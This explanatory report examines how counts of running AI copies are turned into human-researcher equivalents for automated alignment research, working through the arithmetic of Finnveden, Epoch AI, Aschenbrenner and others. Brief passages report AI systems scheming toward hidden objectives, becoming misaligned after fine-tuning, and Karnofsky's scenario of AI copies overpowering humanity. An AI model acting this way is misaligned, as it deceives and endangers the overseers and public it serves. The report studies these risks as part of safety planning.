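# Counting AI copies as human-researcher equivalents for alignment work

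## What is being counted when AI copies are called researchers?

An AI copy count is an estimate of how many instances of an AI model a given stock of computing hardware can run at the same time. AI developers and forecasters use copy counts to describe how much research AI systems might do in future. They usually convert the copies into people, using phrases such as millions of "human-researcher equivalents" or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One of the newest estimates comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's present hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

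These numbers matter for AI safety because several plans for keeping advanced AI under control rely on AI systems to do most of the necessary research. Whether such a plan is realistic depends on how much a million copies would get done, which depends first on what is being counted.

### Models and copies

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Software, rather than engineers, sets each weight during training, adjusting it repeatedly as the model processes huge amounts of text and other data, until the model's output becomes useful. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips and supplies some text. The chips then calculate a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

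A copy is one running instance of the model. An operator can run many copies from the same weights at once, each with its own task and record of the work so far. A developer can prepare one model and then start as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas a company that hires a thousand people has to teach each of them the job.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a small example, in which five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on the same fault in a model's behaviour. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching the web or writing and running code. All five agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so they used the same weights.

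Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A training run can occupy a large stock of chips for three months or more, while one copy of the finished model runs on only a tiny fraction of them. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run a great many copies.

### Alignment research

"Alignment" has many definitions, some of which conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's leading models have. Much current work therefore defines alignment in terms of behaviour, as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Alignment research means finding methods that achieve this and checking whether they have worked.

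The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides alignment research by how people can judge the results. Empirical alignment research consists mainly of experiments on AI systems. In one of his examples, a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, finished language models became notably misaligned after being fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on examples of insecure code. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this, vary the code, and see whether the result holds.

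Conceptual alignment research covers questions that nobody can yet settle by experiment or mathematical proof, so researchers have to judge answers by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's examples include the work of Christiano and colleagues (2021) on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally when the people asking cannot check the answer. Depth and originality do not make research conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research, because physicists could test it with measurements and mathematics. Some alignment questions began as conceptual in this sense but became testable once models grew more capable.

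### The headcounts, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky published an early count of AI copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He was writing about danger rather than research, and wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by weight of numbers. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do almost any intellectual task a person can do remotely. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky expressed this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. To explain why training takes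 so much more computation than running a copy, he compared what Microsoft spent on developing Windows with what it costs one user to run it.

OpenAI based an alignment plan on a similar idea. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the effort. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would then ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI didn't say how many copies it would run, and scaling up could mean more copies, faster copies or more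 computation for each one.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with that team, estimated how large the workforce could be. He wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that the chips available around 2027 could run "perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents" day and night. He used a rough guess that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, and he left half of the chips free for experiments. He added that the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible. In a later chapter, *Superalignment*, he argued that if people could align the first somewhat superhuman systems well enough to trust them, they would have millions of automated researchers, smarter than the best human ones, to work on aligning the systems after that.

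The best-known wording is "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The phrase sums up his description of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have all the tools of a person who works at a computer, and could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself. Developers could reuse the model's training resources "to run millions of instances of it", a figure he matched to the computing clusters projected for about 2027. The model would "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed", an estimate he based on 2024 systems that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The instances could work on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues do.

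Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he then asks the reader to picture 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The figure is part of a thought experiment about what a national security adviser should fear from such a country, and Amodei does not derive it from any amount of hardware.

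The 2024 essay also sets limits on what the country of geniuses could do. Amodei proposes that people think about "marginal returns to intelligence", by which he means how much extra intelligence helps when something else may be in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and other people take time to respond. In science, many experiments also have to come one after another, each building on the last.
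- The need for data. Particle physicists have a wide range of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, the requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down, and an aligned AI would respect many of these constraints.
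- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, though AI cannot change physical laws.

### What one "researcher" stands for

The headcounts use different units. Karnofsky's unit is an amount of labour, one copy running for a year. Amodei counts instances and states their speed separately. Aschenbrenner includes speed in his count, so one copy that produces tokens at ten times the human rate counts as ten researchers. If speed means the same thing in both essays, a million of Amodei's instances would be 10 million to 100 million researchers on Aschenbrenner's scale. Chan and colleagues count top researchers, which is a higher standard than counting average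 staff.

A human-researcher equivalent is the amount of AI labour said to match one human researcher working at normal speed. Aschenbrenner matches the two by rate of thought, in tokens per minute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) matches them by results, measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution without advanced AI. Its projections assume that this effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, so that doubling the number of copies doubles the contribution.

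### Labour, calendar time and progress

A headcount also does not distinguish between labour supplied, calendar time saved and progress made. Labour is the quantity of work done. 100 million researchers working for one day do as much work as about 274,000 working for a year. Calendar time is how long people have to wait for a result. Progress is what people have learned or become able to do by the end.

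On the same hardware, a developer can sometimes finish work sooner by running fewer, faster copies, even though they do less total labour. *Situational Awareness* cites an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. Total labour falls to a fifth, but a chain of reasoning that would have taken 25 days takes one, so a developer in a hurry might well choose the single copy.

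The pace of progress can increase far less than the amount of research labour. Aschenbrenner wrote of a tenfold acceleration from a million times more research effort, which would compress a decade of advances in AI methods into a year. He thought this conservative if anything, though he expected the automated researchers to be held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, as well as by diminishing returns to extra effort.

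Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He thinks researchers have to repeat experiments some irreducible number of times, and that each round takes a certain time however intelligent the researcher is. Massive parallel work may get more out of each round, but it can't reduce the number of rounds below that minimum.

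Calendar time matters for alignment because the work has to produce results before more dangerous systems arrive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the kind of programme the AI copies would work in. Many instances of one generation of AI, together with human researchers, study how to align the next generation. They then estimate the probability that the new system is free of "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which joins the workforce studying its own successor. Each round of research therefore has a deadline, and the deadlines may be close together. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought that AI might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. On that timetable, an alignment result that takes two years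 comes too late, however many copies work on it.

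## How is a copy count calculated?

In May 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a post on automating alignment research. The post includes a calculation that starts with computer chips and ends with a count of alignment researchers. Finnveden imagined a cautious group of AI developers some months ahead of everyone else. The group keeps advancing until its next system would be too dangerous to build, then stops and puts all its AI labour into alignment until its rivals catch up. He wanted to know how much alignment research the group could do with each month of its lead.

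### From chips to researchers

The hardware figure comes from a companion post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, in which Finnveden estimates how many tokens a developer could generate on the chips it had just used for training. He puts the combined speed of the world's suitable chips at about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and assumes that the developer trained one model on a quarter of that capacity for a year.

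To find the size of the model he used the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a 2022 result that recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. (A parameter is one of the numbers in the model's weights.) For a model with p parameters, the steps are:

- Generating one token takes about 4p operations. The arithmetic itself needs 2p, and Finnveden doubled it because he expected to get only half of the chips' rated speed.
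- Training on one token takes three times as much, or 12p. With 20p tokens to train on, the whole run takes 240p² operations.
- A year at 10²¹ operations per second supplies about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, so p is about 11 trillion.
- The same chips can then generate 10²¹ ÷ 4p tokens per second, which is about 23 million.

The alignment calculation rounds this down to 20 million tokens per second. Finnveden divided that by the speed of a single copy to get the number of copies. Large models in 2023 produced 30 to 40 tokens per second, and he guessed that future ones would produce 50, which gives 400,000 copies.

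He then needed an exchange rate between AI and human research labour. He assumed that 100 tokens produce as much alignment progress as a human researcher does in one second, and that ten copies write ten of those tokens each. Ten copies therefore count as one researcher, and 400,000 copies count as 40,000 human-researcher equivalents. Each copy actually writes 50 tokens per second, five times the ten required, so the whole group works at five times human speed.

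Finnveden also adjusted for working hours, counting eight a day for humans and 24 for chips. An AI running at five times human speed would therefore do 15 months of human work per calendar month, and a group with a six-month lead would get seven and a half years of research done in that time.

Finnveden's published answer, however, is 15,000 researchers working for 15 months for each month of lead, rather than 40,000. In a footnote, he starts from the unrounded 23 million tokens per second, which at 100 tokens per second for each researcher equals 230,000 researchers at human speed. Dividing by 15 gives about 15,000. This looks like a slip, because the 15 includes the threefold gain from working day and night and the 230,000 doesn't. On his own assumptions, researchers who never stopped would do the work of 690,000 people on eight-hour days, and dividing that by 15 gives 46,000, about three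 times his published figure.

He also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of twelve, which would take 3,000 times as many chips. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would be only about 32 times as large, so generating each token would take about 32 times as much computation. The developer could therefore run roughly 100 times as many copies, which would raise Finnveden's figure from 15,000 researchers to 1.5 million.

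### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from 20 million tokens per second and applies the eight-hour day consistently. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Researchers | Months of work per calendar month | Researcher-months per calendar month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's inputs | 40,000 | 15 | 600,000 |
| 10 tokens per researcher-second, from one copy | 400,000 | 15 | 6 million |
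| 1,000 tokens, from 100 copies writing 10 each | 4,000 | 15 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 tokens, from 10 copies writing 100 each | 40,000 | 1.5 | 60,000 |
| Each copy writes 10 tokens per second | 200,000 | 3 | 600,000 |
| Each copy writes 500 tokens per second | 4,000 | 150 | 600,000 |
| Humans work 24 hours a day | 40,000 | 5 | 200,000 |
| Humans work eight hours, five days a week | 40,000 | 21 | 840,000 |

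The exchange rate affects the total more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Finnveden admits that he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. Whether the tokens must be written in sequence also matters. If a copy has to write 100 tokens one after another to match one human second, it works at half human speed while the chips are running, and a six-month lead yields only nine months of research.

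Changing the speed of each copy doesn't change the total amount of work, but it does change the equivalent number of people and how long they work, from 200,000 people for three months to 4,000 people for more than twelve years. The length of the working day is only a convention for describing the result, since the chips do the same work in every case.

### The inputs since 2023

Finnveden's inputs were forecasts for a model that nobody had built, but *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, makes a similar calculation for a real company. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, or 44% of its total stock. It arrives at about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5, both from this hardware and, separately, from the number of messages that ChatGPT users send. That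 is 220 million tokens per second from one company, eleven times Finnveden's figure.

Smaller models account for much of the difference. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, while Finnveden's model has 11 trillion. Epoch AI was more pessimistic about chip performance, assuming chips deliver 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Long tasks could lower that percentage, because research agents tend to build up long records of their work, and a copy with a long record spends more time fetching data from memory.

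Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI applied this estimate only to tasks that AI could already do. The interval is wide mostly because the exchange rate is uncertain. The next table converts several published rates to the same unit and applies each to Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day, assuming eight-hour workdays.

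| Source and basis of the rate | Tokens per researcher-second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: a guess at how fast people think | 1.7 | 400 million |
| Epoch AI: people think at 380 words a minute | 8 | 80 million |
| Chan and colleagues: tokens that models wrote in research tests of up to eight hours | 17 | 38 million |
| Epoch AI: tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks | 28 to 280 | 2.4 to 24 million |
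| Finnveden: a guess at equal alignment progress | 100 | 6.6 million |

With the same chips and the same model, the workforce ranges from 2.4 million to 400 million. Finnveden's made-up rate falls within the range that Epoch AI took from actual software tasks, which gives it some support, but nobody has measured the rate for alignment research. Epoch AI also reports that a different method, dividing the available computation by a guess at what a human brain performs, yields only about 100,000 workers.

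Chan and colleagues use this kind of calculation to estimate that a single developer will be able to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They divide 10¹³ tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million, then allow a factor of ten either way. The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models wrote in test runs of up to eight hours. It measures how much text a model produces in a working day, not whether that text is worth a day of an expert's time. The estimate is therefore conditional on expert-level systems that cost as much to run as today's models.

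That condition may be too generous. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden argues that developers will be able to generate far more tokens per second than there are human AI researchers. So when AI first contributes more to AI research than people do, the average token will be worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. The early systems would make up the difference by thinking at length, splitting tasks into small pieces, or generating many solutions and choosing one. These methods use more tokens per task, which lowers the headcount.

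### More copies or faster copies

In the first table, the total stays at 20 million tokens per second however fast each copy runs. On real hardware, running copies faster lowers the total that the same number of chips can produce. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, but it can use one read for a whole batch of copies, so it generates more tokens per second with a large batch. To make each copy faster, an operator spreads the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and they are idle for some of the time while those results arrive.

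*Situational Awareness* converts 100 million researchers at about five times human speed into 1 million at about 100 times human speed. It uses Jacob Steinhardt's rule, which trades k³ copies for one that runs k² times as fast. The conversion seems to count speed twice, because the 100 million figure already includes the fivefold speed. If so, there are only 20 million copies at five times human speed, and the rule with k = 5 converts them into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed.

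Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, asked why companies don't serve models much faster if this rule holds. He found that communication between chips sets a limit. In a simplified version of his model, with the most efficient batch size, the time to generate one token is

2Lrt(√n − 1) + W/(nB)

Here n is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (four in a standard design) and t the delay for one message between chips, about a millionth of a second. W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the number of bytes one chip can read per second. Adding chips shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. Beyond a certain number, adding more slows the model down, so its speed has a maximum whatever the budget. For large models, a token generated at that speed costs about three times as much as the cheapest one.

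Erdil compared his calculated speed limit with the fastest commercial services on Nvidia chips in 2024. One ran Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at about 150 tokens per second, which was within a factor of two of the limit. At Finnveden's rate of ten sequential tokens per human second, 150 tokens per second is 15 times human speed, and the limit is below 30 times. A developer with such chips could not have run a copy of this model at 100 times human speed at any price. Newer or more specialised chips can change the limit.

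Developers now sell extra speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, and for Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $16 per million input tokens. The ordinary price implied by Anthropic's cache discounts is $8. If output prices have the same ratio, a customer on a fixed budget can run a fifth as many copies at 2.5 times the speed, which produces half as many tokens in total. Under Steinhardt's rule, the loss would be only about 37%, but prices also include any profit the seller adds.

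*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a developer could also use extra hardware to run fewer but smarter models, or to let each one reason for longer, rather than to add copies or speed them up. The copy count would then stay flat or fall while the research improved.

### One exchange rate for many kinds of work

Suppose a copy writes 50 tokens per second and works on a software task that takes a person an hour. Matching by hours counts the copy as one worker, because it runs for one hour for each hour the person works. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for such a task, which would take the copy between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. Matching by time to finish therefore counts the copy as between 0.18 and 1.8 workers.

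The count can also be based on cost. The person might earn $50 to $100 for that hour, and the tokens would cost $1 to $10 at Epoch AI's price, so one person's pay buys between 5 and 100 completed tasks. This is useful for a company deciding whom to employ, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers a developer has when it can't buy more chips at short notice.

Matching by output is closest to what an alignment plan needs, but hardest to do with a single number. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts did to an AI safety research problem, while GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days. A copy counts as more than one expert on the first kind of task, but no number of copies equals one expert on a task that the model can't do with any number of tokens.

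Even on a single kind of task, the quality of a copy's work depends on how many tokens it spends. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments, and scores them by how efficiently they use the computation those experiments need. Claude Opus 5.0 scored higher as it spent more tokens. A setup that made it think for longer than its ordinary maximum was 1.38 times as efficient as that maximum, for 53% more total cost, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. A developer can therefore choose between running more copies that each spend fewer tokens and running fewer copies that each spend more.

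An average rate can hide differences in speed between tasks. Suppose a human researcher would need 100 hours for a project, 50 to write code for experiments and 50 to judge what the results mean. A copy that writes code ten times as fast but takes twice as long to judge results would need 105 hours, 5 for the code and 100 for the judging. Averaging its two speeds gives 5.25 times human speed, which would wrongly suggest that it could finish in 19 hours. On a project with 90 hours of code and 10 of judging, the same copy would finish in 29 hours. If it can't judge results at all, even a million copies could only write the code, not finish the project.

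Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes this objection to standard economic models of research, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then however many copies there are, research capacity cannot exceed

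(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times that of the human staff alone. The number σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, unlimited copies that can do half the tasks raise research capacity about 6-fold at most, and copies that can do 90% of them about 370-fold. If extra work on one task can't make up for another at all (σ = 0), the limit with half the tasks automated is only twofold.

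### A workforce that grows without new chips

The count also rises over time because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that, once AI can do all of AI research and development, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

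They base this on the falling price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's score on a mathematics test. Depending on the test, the price has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A 100-fold gain would take about two years at the slowest of these rates and eight months at the fastest. But part of the fall comes from better chips, as they acknowledge, and those don't help a developer whose hardware stays the same.

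Estimates that isolate software progress find slower gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps profit margins low. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, it finds that prices fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain takes a little over four years. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, or five years for a 100-fold gain, though he considers anything from a little over two years to eleven plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumed tenfold a year, which would take two years. This evidence supports "years" much better than "months", unless the automated researchers themselves speed up the search for efficiencies, as Chan and colleagues think they could.

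Full automation is a large assumption here. Without it, Tadepalli's ceiling applies, and each additional copy adds less because copies can't do the remaining tasks. The workforce also does AI research in general, so a developer would have to decide how much of it to assign to alignment. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so if the human staff stayed fixed, the copies would have to supply all of the growth in research effort just to maintain the current pace.

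## How much faster does research go when researchers are multiplied?

A company that builds a second, identical factory can make at least twice as many goods, because the new factory can do everything the old one does. But a second research team that does the same project and writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the ideas in the first paper. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) uses this contrast in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to argue that extra researchers speed up progress only if the work splits into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine.

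A copy count therefore needs a conversion before it can predict progress. Economists who study growth have a standard one.

### The parallel exponent

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that many forecasts of AI progress still build on. Tadepalli writes its central equation as

Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, R is the amount of research at that moment, and δ is a constant. The power λ is the parallel exponent. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling research makes progress only 41% faster, and doubling the rate takes four times as much research. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers who work at the same time tend to duplicate one another's work.

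The number β represents a different loss from λ, which applies to people working at the same time. As a field advances, researchers use up its easier discoveries, so each further improvement takes more work for those who come later.

The two are hard to tell apart in historical records because in many fields the number of researchers grew while the remaining ideas got harder, and the data show only the combined result. Tadepalli's own estimates are ratios that contain both λ and β. Even the combination is uncertain. The survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports remarkably weak statistical evidence that its measure of research input affects productivity in the United States at all. The best data came from computer chess, where the estimated return was 0.825, so each doubling of research effort produced a little less than one doubling of output.

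Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of the exponent and got an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the resources speeds up progress by only about 15%. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by labour, the measure closest to adding AI copies. They also found some publication bias, meaning the published estimates are not a fair sample of all the estimates researchers have made.

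People who forecast AI progress tend to choose higher values, with little evidence for them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, but acknowledges in a footnote that it has no good evidence about the number. It then halves this to 0.3, because it attributes half of software progress to labour and half to the computing power used for experiments. With an exponent of 0.3, 10,000 times as much labour makes software progress 16 times as fast. The paper's range for the exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, which gives a speed-up of between 4-fold and 250-fold.

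### Coding labour, experiments and taste

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, forecasts how fast AI will improve as it takes over its own development. The model has separate terms for coding labour, experiment compute (the hardware that runs experiments) and research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run).

L is the total coding labour of humans and AI copies. The model converts it into effective labour:

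L̃ = L^λ, with λ about 0.5

The forecasters call the result "serial" labour because it expresses extra workers as extra speed: 10,000 times as many coders have the same effect as the original coders working 100 times as fast. This is a reason to prefer faster copies to more copies. Under Jacob Steinhardt's rule, a developer can replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, the 125 copies do about 11 times as much work as one copy at ordinary speed, so the fast copy does more than twice as much as all 125. Where hardware allows the trade, it gets more work done whenever λ is below two-thirds.

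Experiment compute, C, has diminishing returns of its own:

C̃ = C^0.65

Doubling the hardware for experiments therefore adds 57% to effective compute. The model combines the two effective amounts into experiment throughput, X:

X = (αC̃^ρ + (1 − α)L̃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ were 1, enough labour could fully make up for a shortage of compute, whereas if ρ were a large negative number, the scarcer of the two would determine the result. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, but each further increase helps less.

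Finally, the model multiplies X by research taste to get research effort. At any given level of software, twice the research effort makes software improve twice as fast.

Suppose L and C both start at 1, and a developer multiplies its coding labour by 10,000 while experiment compute stays the same. For illustration, let α be 0.5.

- Effective labour rises to 10,000^0.5, which is 100. Effective compute stays at 1.
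- 100^(−0.155) is 0.49, so the bracket comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.49, or 0.745.
- X is 0.745^(1/−0.155), which is about 6.7.

With 10,000 times the labour, research goes 6.7 times as fast. The 100-fold growth in the automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would make research 2.9 times as fast. The next table repeats the 10,000-fold example with other values of λ.

| Parallel exponent λ | Effective labour | Throughput X |
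|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 |

Effective labour varies about 1,600-fold across the table, but throughput varies only about ninefold, because the shortage of experiment compute limits it in every row. With α at 0.5, even unlimited labour can't raise X above about 88. If the developer also had 10,000 times as much experiment compute, X would rise to about 190.

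The ceiling of 88 depends on α, and the forecasters are very unsure about the real ceiling. Their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. With α set to match each end of that interval and the other numbers at their medians, 10,000 times the labour gives a speed-up of 1.4-fold to 8.8-fold.

L is also not simply the number of copies, because tasks that copies can't do limit the total, as in Tadepalli's model. Adding copies therefore increases L slowly until the copies can do every task.

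Better taste can speed up research as much as a large increase in labour. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Raising a company from median taste to that level would increase the 6.7-fold speed-up to 25-fold.

Some of the same forecasters had already discounted headcount heavily in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system that writes code better than any human. The scenario equates them to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, or 1.5 million such coders at normal speed. Because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour, they make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. The company's previous system, which was not quite as good as the best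 human engineers, had already tripled the pace. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because the copies still lack research taste. The fourfold figure is a guess in a story, but it shows how much forecasters who expect very rapid progress think a headcount can overstate the speedup.

### A limit on how many can work at once

Trammell objects that the standard models let research go arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. His example is a project to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

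Jones's equation has no such restriction. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so making a year's progress in ten minutes requires a 52,560-fold speed-up. In the equation, with λ at 0.5, that speed-up requires about 2.8 billion times as many researchers.

This objection only partly applies to the AI Futures Model. With experiment compute fixed and α at 0.5, a year's progress takes at least four days, however many coders there are. But that limit comes from a shortage of hardware, so if labour and experiment compute both grew without limit, the speed of research would too.

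Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model,

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, what parallelization technology can absorb)

Suppose today's tools let 10,000 copies work usefully on a problem, and a developer has a million. In the standard model with λ = 0.5, the million copies work ten times as fast as 10,000 would, but in Trammell's model they work no faster until the tools improve.

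He gives two reasons why the tools can absorb only so much. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try. A developer can't avoid the waiting by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

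The limit matters most for a feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which automated researchers build better AI, and better AI enlarges the automated workforce. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs grow. The conclusions of the standard models then survive.
- Parallelization technology improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs grow. Progress still accelerates explosively, but it takes longer.
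- Parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

He doesn't know which case applies to AI research, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. That could change if the number of researchers suddenly grows much faster than the tools for coordinating them.

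AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies need no education, and they can start with the same record of earlier work, so they don't need time to settle into a project. They can share code, experiment logs and other results in machine-readable form. They presumably won't leave to found a rival company, which Trammell notes helps technology a great deal in some economic models. He expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number that can work together, though a fast-growing workforce could eventually reach the new limit. At present, copies of the same model also have very similar biases, so they tend to miss the same ideas.

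The AI Futures Model does not include parallelization technology, but in a 2026 update one of its forecasters allowed for similar problems, namely unknown serial bottlenecks. These are steps in real research that have to happen in order and that a mathematical model might leave out. With 25% probability, he imposed a six-month minimum on the time between full automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

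### Why more labour could still matter a great deal

A fourfold or sevenfold speed-up is small next to a million copies but very large next to any normal change in the pace of research. Some researchers also think that AI labour could do considerably more. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), approach the question by imagining what would happen if AI companies had much less labour than they do. They compare three companies with the same total amount of computing to spend:

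| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

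NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. SlowCorp has to use the same amount of computing in one week, with a fifth of the staff and no outstanding researchers. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, thinks NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one.

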